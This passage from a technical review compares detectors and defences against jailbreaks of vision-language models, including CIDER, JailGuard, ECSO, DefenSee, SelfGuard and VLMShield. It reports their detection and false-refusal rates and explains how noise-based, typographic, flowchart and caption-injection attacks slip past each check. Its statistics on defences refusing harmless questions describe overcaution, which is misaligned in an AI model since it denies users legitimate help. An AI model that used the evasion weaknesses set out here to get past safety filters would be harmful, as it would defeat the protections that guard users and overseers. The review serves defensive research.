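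Xu and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with a non-local means filter, an older method that averages each pixel with others whose surroundings look alike. Attacks succeeded about as often as before on three of the four models, including Qwen-VL, where they succeeded slightly less often with the filter (0.8% compared with 1.1%). On the fourth, LLaVA, the success rate rose from zero to 8.1%. The noise in these attacks must be fragile if such a simple filter disturbs it enough for CIDER to detect it. The diffusion model preserved more of the models' usefulness, with an average score of 18.5 on ordinary questions compared with 17.2 for the filter.

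CIDER added 1.02 seconds per input on average, whatever the length of the answer, raising LLaVA's response time from 6.39 to 7.41 seconds. JailGuard, which checks an input by having the model answer several altered copies of it, took roughly eight times as long as the undefended model. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests on other hardware, in which CIDER took between 0.75 and 1.38 seconds per input.

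### What CIDER costs ordinary users

CIDER lowered the models' scores on MM-Vet, the test of ordinary questions about pictures, by about 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the outright refusal of any input that CIDER flags, and suggest using several thresholds for different types of content.

The size of the loss also points to a problem with the threshold. If CIDER had flagged 5% of the MM-Vet questions, as its calibration suggests, the scores should have fallen by about 5%. They fell by much more, so CIDER must have flagged far more of the questions.

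The calibration pairs probably explain this. A harmful request has little similarity to an unrelated photograph, so denoising the photograph can reduce that similarity only slightly. The drop can be much larger when a question about a dog's breed is paired with a photograph of that dog. The losses by skill fit this explanation. Recognition, knowledge and language generation suffered most, while reading text, spatial awareness and mathematics hardly changed. Many questions testing those last three skills come with signs, diagrams or printed sums, whose content should survive smoothing better than the fine detail of a photograph.

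Liang and colleagues found stronger evidence of the same problem. They used AUROC to measure how well CIDER separated attacks from safe inputs, which were 400 ordinary questions with pictures from MM-Vet v2, a later version of the test. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe input, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

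CIDER scored 0.72 with Qwen2.5-VL, 0.43 with CogVLM and 0.30 with LLaVA-1.6 on the attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, the one CIDER's developers had studied. With LLaVA-1.6, CIDER ranked an ordinary question as more suspicious than an attack about 70% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the 79.7% that Xu and colleagues report, unless the choice of safe inputs accounts for most of the difference. Liang and colleagues also used newer models and different harmful requests, which may explain part of it. A developer using CIDER would need to set the threshold on the pictures and questions that real users send. No threshold will work well if the drops for those inputs overlap with the drops for attacks as much as they did on LLaVA-1.6.

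CIDER can also flag harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on image-text combinations of this kind, and CIDER flagged 12.4% of them.

### Answering from the cleaned image instead of refusing

CIDER already makes a denoised copy of each image, and Xu and colleagues tested a variant, CIDER-de, that gives the model this copy instead of refusing. The model's scores on ordinary questions hardly fell, because after a false alarm it still answered, using a slightly smoothed image. But the variant lost much of CIDER's protection.

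In an earlier experiment, denoising steadily reduced the similarity between noisy images and harmful requests, but many of the denoised images still worked as jailbreaks. Denoising therefore changes the embedding enough to reveal an attack, but doesn't always prevent it from working.

Some of those jailbreaks might have succeeded even without leftover noise, because the typed request is still harmful after the image is cleaned, and a model like LLaVA-1.5 answers some harmful requests whatever the image. Standard CIDER also blocks these requests whenever the image is noisy, so part of its advantage over CIDER-de comes from refusing requests that the model should have refused anyway.

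The model also answers from the cleaned image under DiffPure and under DiffCAP, which Fu and colleagues propose. DiffCAP adds random noise until the image's embedding changes little from one step to the next, then runs the denoiser, so each image gets roughly as much cleaning as it needs. Fu and colleagues tested it on captioning, question answering and classification, where the aim is to recover the correct answer. Cleaning an image well enough for those tasks may still leave a harmful request in the model's input.

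### Why images without noise leave little to measure

Xu and colleagues claim that CIDER works against perturbation attacks only, and state that its effect on other jailbreaks is uncertain. The formula shows why. Write $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ for embeddings scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity is then the product $\hat u\cdot\hat v$, and the drop at any stage is

$$\cos(u_0,v)-\cos(u_k,v)=(\hat u_0-\hat u_k)\cdot\hat v\;\le\;\|\hat u_0-\hat u_k\|_2 .$$

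The right-hand side is the distance that cleaning moves the image's embedding, which doesn't depend on the text. If cleaning hardly moves the embedding, the drop must be small whatever the user types. With a threshold of 0.05, a sticky note whose scaled embedding moves by less than 0.05 will always pass, even beside a harmful request.

Typographic attacks have a further advantage because CIDER compares the image only with the typed text. In the sticky note example, the harmful request is in the image and the typed text is the harmless "please help with the note", so CIDER never measures the image's similarity to the harmful request. Even if the denoiser erased every letter, CIDER would measure only how much less the image looked like a note.

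An ordinary photograph of a neighbour's parcel has no adversarial noise to remove. Denoising may blur the label slightly and change the image's similarity to the text a little in either direction, as it would if someone asked an honest question about their own parcel.

Denoisers also alter images that contain no computed noise, so the drop is rarely exactly zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran CIDER's official code, with the diffusion denoiser, on three collections of jailbreaks that rely on lettering and generated pictures. The AUROC was 0.67 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.69 on images from the FigStep attack and 0.61 on JailBreakV-28K, which is better than guessing but too low to be useful. When they tested CIDER on a mix of MM-SafetyBench attacks and harmless inputs that look alarming, only 12.9% of the inputs it flagged were attacks.

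One result from Liang and colleagues seems to contradict the formula. On Qwen2.5-VL, CIDER scored 0.94 against FC-Attack, which draws the harmful request as a flowchart and adds no computed noise. A denoiser may well damage thin lines and small lettering more than it damages a photograph, which would produce a large drop. But on the same model CIDER scored only 0.15 against MML, which also manipulates the prompt instead of computing noise. The gap suggests that CIDER responds to the style of the pictures, so it would presumably flag a harmless flowchart as readily as a harmful one.

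In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own early implementation of CIDER on six kinds of image that carry harmful requests as visible text or diagrams. It scored 0.515, and at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless images it caught 1.0% of the attacks. They warn that this implementation had errors and used a different denoiser, and they do not offer the scores as evidence about the published method. Independently of the scores, they explain that CIDER misses such attacks because it assumes that an attack has added noise to the pixels, and images of text contain none.

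Xu and colleagues designed CIDER to catch noise in an image, not lettering. For typographic attacks, they suggest optical character recognition, software that reads the words in a picture but can't detect the noise. A service could run both. The character recognition software would find the request on the sticky note, but only a name and an address on the parcel.

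## JailGuard and DefenSee: comparing answers, and comparing the text with a description of the image

CIDER can detect only attacks that a denoiser disturbs. Other checks use text instead of image embeddings. JailGuard has the protected model answer several altered copies of an input and compares the answers. ECSO and DefenSee turn the image into a written description so that a model can assess harmful content as text.

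### How JailGuard measures disagreement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *JAILGUARD* that jailbreaks which work with one image often fail with a slightly rotated or blurred copy, whereas answers to ordinary questions stay much the same. JailGuard therefore makes eight altered copies of each input. By default, it chooses one change at random for each copy of an image: blurring (45% of the time), rotation (34%) or posterisation (21%), which reduces the number of colour shades.

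The protected model answers all eight copies, and a program turns each answer into a vector by averaging the embeddings of its words. If $S_{i,k}$ is the cosine similarity between answers $i$ and $k$, dividing each similarity by the total for answer $i$ gives that answer a profile:

$$Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_{m}S_{i,m}} .$$

The profile shows how similar the answer is to each of the eight, including itself. JailGuard compares the profiles of every two answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

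$$D_{i,j}=\sum_{k}Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)} .$$

The result is zero for identical profiles and grows as they differ. JailGuard flags an image input if any of these values reaches 0.025.

Here is an invented example with three copies instead of eight. A user asks for a cruel poem about a colleague and attaches a holiday photograph with computed noise. The model writes a poem for the first two copies and refuses the third. The poems have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the refusal. The first poem's profile is then (0.417, 0.375, 0.208), the refusal's is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and the divergence is

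$$0.417\ln\frac{0.417}{0.25}+0.375\ln\frac{0.375}{0.25}+0.208\ln\frac{0.208}{0.5}\approx 0.18 .$$

This is about seven times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the input. If the model had written three poems with similarities of 0.95, the largest divergence would have been about 0.001, and the input would have passed.

The measure can miss an attack when all eight answers are refusals, because refusals also resemble each other. JailGuard therefore uses a separate rule to flag any input for which every answer contains a stock refusal phrase.

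### What JailGuard detected

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard's image checks on MiniGPT-4 with 600 harmless inputs and 400 attacks, half using computed noise and half typographic. JailGuard detected 88.25% of the attacks, and 74% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. That works out to 353 attacks caught and 124 false alarms, or about one in five harmless inputs flagged. The result may somewhat overstate JailGuard's accuracy, since the developers chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the same data.

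Xu and colleagues, who developed CIDER, obtained much more varied results when they ran JailGuard against perturbation attacks on five models.

| Protected model | Attacks detected | Running time, as a multiple of the undefended model's |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32.25% | 8.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.50% | 8.32 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% | 8.48 |
| Qwen-VL | 77.50% | 8.05 |
| GPT-4V | 94.00% | 8.08 |

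CIDER's rate was 79.7%, so JailGuard did better only on GPT-4V.

The running time covers eight answers produced one after another. A service that controls its own model could produce them together. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would take one to two seconds per input but need about 25% more memory on MiniGPT-4. Making fewer copies takes less computation but misses more attacks. In a smaller test, the detection rate for image attacks rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32. False alarms rose too, and accuracy was usually highest with 6 to 14 copies.

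### Why the protected model has to refuse some copies

JailGuard contains no description of what is harmful. It relies on the protected model's own refusals, which it makes easier to notice by asking the same thing eight times. Suppose each copy of an attack has a probability $p$ of making the model refuse, independently of the others, and a single refusal is enough to exceed the threshold. JailGuard then detects the attack with probability

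$$1-(1-p)^8 .$$

The detection rate is 34% if a model refuses only 5% of copies, and 94% if it refuses 30%. If the model never refuses, the rate is zero, apart from disagreements unrelated to safety. Real copies are not independent, but the calculation shows how a modest tendency to refuse can produce a high detection rate, and why JailGuard detects little without that tendency. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude models without safety training from its scope.

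Xu and colleagues attribute the low detection rate on InstructBLIP to poor safety training, but they also describe the model as strongly resistant to these attacks, few of which succeeded. InstructBLIP may often have given answers that neither refused nor helped. Such answers can agree with each other, so JailGuard would pass the input, but no harm would result. The two sets of detection rates are hard to compare because Xu and colleagues counted every attack input, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked.

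Xu and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded slightly more often with JailGuard than without it on InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and GPT-4V. A filter that only blocks inputs can't make an attack more effective, so the increase is probably random variation between runs.

JailGuard can catch some attacks that leave CIDER with nothing to measure. Rotating or blurring a photograph of a sticky note may stop the model from reading the harmful request, and its answers will then differ. But the same changes may make a harmless shopping list unreadable and cause a false alarm. Open-ended requests also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking for names for a friendly chat group, which produces different suggestions every time.

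Some of the attacks that JailGuard misses matter more than others for compositional harm. Zhang and colleagues trace most of its errors to the random mix of alterations, since JailGuard would have classified those inputs correctly using one kind of alteration alone. The attacks it would still miss are mainly milder harmful questions, which the model tends to treat as harmless and answer. One was a request for a story about moving valuables across a border unnoticed. The request with the photograph of a neighbour's parcel may well belong in this group. If the model treats telling the courier that the parcel belongs to the user as harmless, it will write eight similar notes, and JailGuard will pass the request.

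The tests also don't show how well JailGuard detects attacks from an attacker who knows how it works and controls the image. Its developers tested adaptive attacks only on text, and these lowered detection by up to six percentage points.

### ECSO: answering from a caption

A model that gives a harmful answer can often recognise it as harmful afterwards. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to classify 1,000 of its own answers, half of them unsafe, and it got more than 95% right. They also gave five models harmful typed requests with ordinary pictures. Four of the models answered harmlessly only about 20% of the time, but all five did so nearly every time when the pictures were removed. This is good evidence that much of a language model's tendency to refuse survives visual training.

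Their method, ECSO, uses both findings:

1. The model answers the image and text as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption for the image, guided by the user's question.
4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

ECSO needs no training, and harmless requests rarely get past the second step. On three ordinary tests, the models wrongly judged 0% to 4.6% of their answers harmful. In those cases the user still got an answer based on the caption, so test scores hardly changed.

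The table gives the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight of the 13 categories in MM-SafetyBench, the collection of typographic attacks.

| Image | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Written words | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Picture with written words | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The paper reports lower averages for the undefended model in the last two rows (31.7% and 32.1%), but its category results and stated gains are both consistent with the figures here.

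ECSO's last step leaves out the image. When Gou and colleagues kept it alongside the caption, the share of harmless answers to harmful typed requests fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. But ECSO can restore only refusals that the language model would have made in text. Gou and colleagues left out five categories because even text-only models did badly on them.

In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested ECSO on newer commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using harmful typed requests disguised as code or formal logic. ECSO did almost nothing against these requests alone, but became much more effective when the researchers attached an unrelated picture. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate of the code attack stayed at 83% without a picture and fell to 10% with one. A blank white image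 worked about as well, so the benefit can't come from the picture's content. The researchers suggest that an attached image triggers the captioning route, but they could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm this.

Attaching a picture to every request is not a practical defence, because it raised refusals of harmless requests to between 20% and 79%. Attackers can also exploit the captions. In a test of 50 requests on GPT-4o mini, an image designed to put misleading instructions into its caption raised the code attack's success rate from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% for the undefended model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues add that developers have largely fixed the weakness to simple typographic attacks in commercial models from 2025 and 2026. Results on LLaVA-1.5 are therefore weak evidence of how much ECSO would help those models.

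### DefenSee: several descriptions and an audit

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to describe the image before the protected model answers. ECSO generates a caption only after the protected model has written an answer and judged it harmful.

The system first analyses the image in three ways. One component draws a heat map that separates the regions a model is most likely to notice from those it may neglect, where an attacker might hide something. Another cuts the main objects out of the background. A third reads any written words. GPT-4o then describes the first two results in text.

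A prompt template combines the descriptions and the written words with the user's request. Under its instructions, the protected model must act as a security auditor and work out whether the request could lead to a harmful answer. If so, the model must give a fixed refusal, and otherwise it must carry out the request safely. For the sticky note, the model would receive both "please help with the note" and the question about reading a flatmate's messages, and could assess them together.

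### DefenSee's results

Wang and colleagues tested DefenSee on two small models, MiniGPT-4 and a version of LLaVA, using all 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench. They compared it with ECSO and with AdaShield, which puts a defensive instruction before the user's text. AdaShield-S always uses the same instruction, while AdaShield-A adapts it to the request. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for images with written words, generated pictures, or both.

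| Defence | MiniGPT-4, words | MiniGPT-4, picture | MiniGPT-4, both | LLaVA, words | LLaVA, picture | LLaVA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.83 | 47.38 | 48.63 | 39.82 | 39.32 | 43.04 |
| ECSO | 41.52 | 45.45 | 42.14 | 36.01 | 36.01 | 33.27 |
| AdaShield-S | 9.82 | 11.37 | 9.82 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| AdaShield-A | 7.20 | 8.78 | 8.33 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| DefenSee | 1.70 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

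DefenSee has the lowest rate in every column, at most 1.7% on MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA, it beats AdaShield-A by no more than about two answers in 1,680, so the case for its added complexity depends on the MiniGPT-4 results.

ECSO's poor results should be read with some caution. Each figure is the average of a score from GPT-4o as judge and a score from a search for refusal phrases, which counts even a harmless answer as a successful attack if it lacks a listed phrase. On legal, financial and health advice, ECSO's rates for written words on MiniGPT-4 were identical to the undefended model's. ECSO replaces only answers that the model classifies as harmful, and MiniGPT-4 presumably did not classify ordinary advice that way. These categories are also among those that Gou and colleagues left out.

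That does not explain the whole difference. For written requests about illegal activities, Gou and colleagues found that ECSO raised the share of harmless answers on LLaVA from 22.7% to 96.9%, while Wang and colleagues found that it only lowered attack success from 37.6% to 32.0%. Gou and colleagues judged the answers with GPT-4 and then checked its verdicts by hand, so I trust their figures more as a measure of harm.

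The phrase list can also mistake harmful instructions for refusals, because it includes "avoid" and "Hello!". GPT-4o's verdicts provide some reassurance about DefenSee's results. For pictures with written words, the phrase search alone gave an attack success rate of 1.79%, so GPT-4o must have judged almost none of the answers unsafe to bring the average down to 0.92%.

Wang and colleagues measured false refusals on the 218 harmless questions in MM-Vet. The two models' results are swapped between the main text and the appendix, so the table omits the model names.

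| Defence | False refusals, one model | False refusals, other model |
|---|---|---|
| ECSO | 3.90% | 3.21% |
| AdaShield-S | 19.04% | 30.28% |
| AdaShield-A | 13.07% | 28.21% |
| DefenSee | 12.16% | 13.76% |

DefenSee refuses roughly one harmless question in eight. AdaShield-A refuses far more on one model, but only about one percentage point more on the other. DefenSee takes 6.68 seconds per input, compared with 5.15 for the undefended models, about 5.3 for AdaShield and more than 15 for ECSO.

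The comparison doesn't show how much of the protection comes from DefenSee's design and how much from GPT-4o, a far more capable model than the two DefenSee protects. AdaShield and ECSO didn't use GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues removed each of the three image components in turn, and the rate for pictures with written words rose from 1.79% to between 1.90% and 2.26%, so no single component matters much. A more informative test would have replaced GPT-4o with one of the small models, or had GPT-4o describe the whole image without the other components.

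### When the audit runs

Auditing every input would cause more false refusals, so DefenSee first decides whether an audit is necessary. It stores a small set of harmful image-text pairs and another of harmless ones. For a new input $x$, it uses CLIP to compute an embedding $\phi(x)$ of the pair, then two scores:

$$s_{\text{mal}}=\max_{m}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(m)\big),\qquad s_{\text{ben}}=1-\max_{b}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(b)\big),$$

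where $m$ runs over the harmful examples and $b$ over the harmless ones. The first score is high if the input resembles a harmful example, and the second if it resembles none of the harmless ones. The thresholds are 0.72 and 0.16. An input exceeds the second threshold when its similarity to the nearest harmless example is below 0.84.

The paper gives two incompatible rules for combining the scores. According to the main text, the audit runs if either score exceeds its threshold, but according to the appendix, it is skipped if either score is below its threshold. The following invented similarities show the difference.

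| Input | Nearest harmful example | Nearest harmless example | Audit under main text | Audit under appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky note with a harmful question | 0.80 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| Harmful request of an unfamiliar kind | 0.50 | 0.60 | yes | no |
| Parcel and note to the courier | 0.50 | 0.90 | no | no |

Under the appendix's rule, a harmful request is not audited whenever it is unlike the stored harmful examples. The main text's rule is safer because it audits any unfamiliar request. But both rules let through a harmful request that looks like an ordinary one, and the protected model then answers it as it would without DefenSee.

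The parcel request is likely to look ordinary. Someone whose own parcel is on the doorstep might upload almost the same photograph and type the same words. Only the name on the label would differ, and that should hardly change the embedding. Wherever the thresholds were set, both requests would therefore be audited or neither would.

The benchmark results are a weak test of this gate because Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds using samples from MM-SafetyBench and MM-Vet. The harmful inputs also look quite different from the harmless ones. MM-SafetyBench questions are often about an activity named in the image, while MM-Vet questions are ordinary questions about pictures.

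### A judgement of harm

In the final step, which Wang and colleagues call a cross-modal consistency check, the auditor has to decide whether the whole request is harmful. The step doesn't measure how well the text and image agree, so the auditor may allow a photograph of a beach with an unrelated question about tax, and should refuse a harmful picture even if the text fits it perfectly.

This makes DefenSee better suited to compositional harm than a similarity test, provided that the audit runs. The result also depends on the model doing the judging. Wang and colleagues criticise ECSO for relying on the protected model's own safety training, yet the protected model also makes the final decision in DefenSee, although with better descriptions and an explicit instruction to look for harm. A good description of an MM-SafetyBench image will often name the harmful activity. For the parcel, the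 description would supply a name and an address, and the auditor would still have to determine whether the user was the person named on the label.

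## SelfGuard: learning what ordinary image-text pairs look like

DefenSee relies partly on stored examples of harmful requests, which go out of date as attackers change their methods. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that instead learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags anything that departs from them. Its training data consisted of 239 harmless image-text pairs and no known jailbreaks. SelfGuard builds on *JailDAM* (2025), an earlier detector that also needed no harmful training pairs and compared each input with a stored list of unsafe concepts.

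### Turning harmless pairs into deviations

Jing and colleagues assume that in an ordinary input the image and text fit together, the request is innocent, and rewording it changes nothing important. A program breaks these patterns one at a time. The table shows how the program might alter a photograph of a kitchen paired with the question "How many chairs are there?"

| Deviation | Text | Image |
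|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | "What breed is the dog?" | unchanged |
| Mismatch | "How many horses are there?" | unchanged |
| Mismatch | unchanged | a black area covers half the picture |
| Harmful meaning | the question with a phrase about fraud inserted | the word "fraud" on the picture |
| Format | the question with an instruction to play a role | a harmless phrase, such as "cute puppy", on the picture |

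GPT-4o wrote the harmful phrases in advance, and they cover 13 concept categories. Few of the altered pairs would work as jailbreaks, but the alterations are meant to move an input in the same directions as a jailbreak would.

### Three tasks and one score

SelfGuard uses CLIP to embed the image as $f_i$ and the text as $f_q$. Small networks then perform three tasks on these embeddings, and detection does not use the protected model.

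The mismatch task trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the image and text do not belong together. The classifier receives both embeddings in full, so it can learn more than their cosine similarity. Its estimate, $S_{\text{mis}}$, is the first part of the score.

The harmful-meaning task compares each embedding $f$ with the stored concepts. If $P$ holds the concepts' embeddings and $d$ is the length of an embedding, the comparison is

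$$z=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{fP^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The result is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, with larger numbers for the concepts closest to the input. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to reproduce these lists. Training also pushes the rebuilt lists of harmless inputs towards an even spread. A list that concentrates on a few harmful concepts should therefore come out wrong, and the error is the second part of the score:

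$$S_{\text{tox}}=\|\hat z_i-z_i\|^2+\|\hat z_q-z_q\|^2 .$$

The format task compares an input with two altered copies of itself. One has a harmless change, such as a cropped image or a paraphrased question, and the other has a role-play instruction. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the input's similarities to these copies, the third part is

$$S_{\text{fmt}}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}} .$$

If the input's similarity is 0.9 to its paraphrase and 0.5 to its role-play copy, this comes to 0.51. If both similarities are 0.9, it rises to 0.69.

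SelfGuard adds the three parts and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$E=\alpha S_{\text{mis}}+\beta S_{\text{fmt}}+\gamma S_{\text{tox}}>\tau .$$

The weights are learned in training, where they multiply the losses of the three tasks. Reducing a weight always reduces the weighted loss, so training would keep shrinking the weights unless something prevented it. Jing and colleagues do not state what prevents this.

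### The threshold

The researchers used known attacks only to choose the threshold $\tau$, which they set using 60 harmless pairs held back from training and 60 attacks from MM-SafetyBench. SelfGuard's accuracy at a fixed threshold therefore depends partly on attack data.

They also tested five thresholds. The reported precision and recall match a test with 218 attacks. The false alarm rates below assume that the harmless inputs were the 218 MM-Vet questions from their other tests.

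| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 74 | 33.9% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 38 | 17.4% |
| 0.40 | 98.2% | 30 | 13.8% |
| 0.45 | 91.7% | 12 | 5.5% |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 2 | 0.9% |

A service that could tolerate false alarms on only 1% of ordinary questions would miss nearly a third of these attacks.

### Detection results

The main tests measured AUROC, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. HiddenDetect, one of the detectors compared, checks a model's internal activations for signs of refusal.

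| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.803 |
| HiddenDetect (13B model) | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| *JailDAM* | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| SelfGuard | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |

SelfGuard also scored between 0.964 and 0.999 on the perturbation attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, although its training included no computed noise. In that attack the user also types a harmful request, so SelfGuard may have reacted to the words rather than the noise. Testing the same requests with clean images would have shown how much the noise contributed to the scores.

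A version called SelfGuard-D adds instructions to the prompt that direct the model to check doubtful inputs and refuse those that look unsafe. It passes safe inputs on unchanged. On MM-SafetyBench, the share of attacks stopped rose from 28.4% to 98.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 14.3% to 94.2% for CogVLM and from 53.2% to 99.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

SelfGuard's advantage over simpler defences nearly disappears on Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models. AdaShield-S, which uses a single fixed instruction, also stopped 99.5% of the attacks there. Its precision implies one false refusal, compared with none for SelfGuard-D. On CogVLM, AdaShield-S stopped only 79.3%, so newer models may follow safety instructions better.

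SelfGuard takes 0.058 seconds to check an input on one consumer GPU, and the full defence takes 0.832 seconds. It is slightly slower than *JailDAM* but much faster than JailGuard.

### Which deviations mattered

Jing and colleagues repeated the detection tests with each task alone and with each pair of tasks. The table gives AUROC.

| Tasks | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
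| Mismatch only | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.916 |
| Harmful meaning only | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Format only | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| Without mismatch | 0.928 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Without harmful meaning | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.920 |
| Without format | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |

Mismatch was the most useful task on FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. On MM-SafetyBench, harmful meaning mattered more.

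The harmful-meaning task depends heavily on how many categories of concept its list covers, with an AUROC of 0.736 for one category and 0.914 for all 13. Part of SelfGuard's success therefore comes from a list of harmful concepts, which ordinary pairs could not supply. MM-SafetyBench also has 13 categories, and if they closely overlap with the list, that test would be easier than an attack on an unlisted subject.

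### False alarms on unusual but harmless requests

Harmless inputs can also differ from ordinary image-text pairs. When the researchers made MM-Vet questions longer, more complex or more formulaic, SelfGuard flagged 20.2% of them, compared with 34.9% for *JailDAM*. SelfGuard still caught 99.1% of the attacks in that test.

Another test used harmless inputs with the warning signs SelfGuard looks for. SelfGuard flagged 3.7% of questions that only loosely matched their picture, 6.9% of role-play requests and 18.3% of questions with alarming words. *JailDAM* flagged 81.7% of the questions with alarming words. The 3.7% rate is surprisingly low for a detector trained to treat mismatch as a deviation. The mismatched questions may have been milder than the random pairings used in training, or one high component may not be enough to push the total score over the threshold.

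The researchers also tested whether SelfGuard merely recognises pictures of text, a kind of control that the SafeMLLM tests lacked. They displayed 250 harmless questions in the style of FigStep's images, varied the fonts and colours, and compared them with 250 similarly altered attacks. SelfGuard's AUROC was 0.998, while *JailDAM*'s was 0.545, close to guessing.

But the control may be incomplete. Each harmless image came with the typed instruction "Answer the question in the image", and the researchers do not state that the attacks used the same instruction. If the attacks did not, SelfGuard could have separated the two groups by their typed text. The nearly perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the 18.3% false alarm rate on alarming words, because the harmless questions came from XSTest, a collection full of such words.

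### A 2025 detector that reads the model's activations

SelfGuard examines inputs from outside the protected model. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) look inside the model instead, in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their theory is that a jailbreak changes the model's answer but leaves traces of the harmful request in its middle layers.

Their method, Learning to Detect, first trains a linear classifier for each layer on 100 harmless questions and 100 plainly harmful requests, all with generated pictures. For layer $l$ with activations $e^l$, the classifier estimates the probability that the request is unsafe:

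$$C_l(e^l)=\sigma(w_l\cdot e^l+b_l).$$

The method keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate and collects their estimates in a list, $S$. An autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs then reconstructs the list as $\hat S$, and the error $\|\hat S-S\|^2$ is the suspicion score. Like SelfGuard, the detector is trained without jailbreaks, but it needs examples of plainly harmful requests.

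Liang and colleagues tested five attacks on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. The average AUROC was 0.9999 on each model when the harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench, a collection of questions about pictures. With MM-Vet v2 instead, the averages fell to between 0.968 and 0.982. On LLaVA-1.6, the average error for harmless inputs was 0.01 on SEED-Bench and 0.11 on MM-Vet v2, so harmless inputs can seem much less ordinary just because they come from a different collection.

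A longer version of the paper adds a sixth attack and a stricter test on MM-Vet v2. When Liang and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, the detector caught an average of 48.7% of attacks on LLaVA-1.6, 76.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and 71.7% on CogVLM. It caught none of the MML attacks, which disguise a request so that the model has to reconstruct it from the image and text.

MML still had an AUROC of 0.96 on LLaVA-1.6 because all the MML attacks had errors between 0.44 and 0.54, well above most harmless questions. But a few harmless questions reached 0.75, so a threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless questions through is too high to catch the MML attacks. For example, a harmless request for Python code to redraw a figure had a higher error than an MML attack.

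The detector took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input, and its networks took 14 seconds to train. Liang and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the internal activations.

### VLMShield: learning from known jailbreaks

In *VLMShield* (April 2026), Qi, Tang and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a small classifier on about 80% of a collection of 22,000 harmless prompts and 22,400 jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K.

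VLMShield also uses CLIP, which accepts only 77 tokens of text at once. VLMShield therefore splits long prompts into overlapping pieces and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to pieces that resemble the rest. It joins this average to the image's embedding, and a three-layer network classifies the result. Each check takes 0.34 seconds.

VLMShield missed 0.19% of the image jailbreaks held back from its training collection and none of the text jailbreaks. On collections that Qi and colleagues describe as outside the training data, it missed none of the FigStep attacks, 0.71% of MM-SafetyBench, 2.13% of HADES, 0.41% of AdvBench-M (text jailbreaks with related pictures) and 1.62% of VLSafe (openly harmful requests). The FigStep and MM-SafetyBench results are weak evidence of generalisation because JailBreakV-28K's image attacks come from those two collections. The low miss rate on HADES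 is stronger evidence.

SelfGuard wrongly flagged 3.67% of the questions in MM-Vet and 0.16% of those in MMBench, both ordinary tests. One was "What is the second step suggested?", asked about a workflow diagram. Adding a few words of context, such as a mention of car maintenance, corrected most of these errors, so innocent-sounding context can evidently lower the suspicion score.

Qi and colleagues did test adaptive attacks with full access to the detector. Most of the attacks minimised

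$$(1-\lambda)L_{\text{harm}}+\lambda L_{\text{evade}},$$

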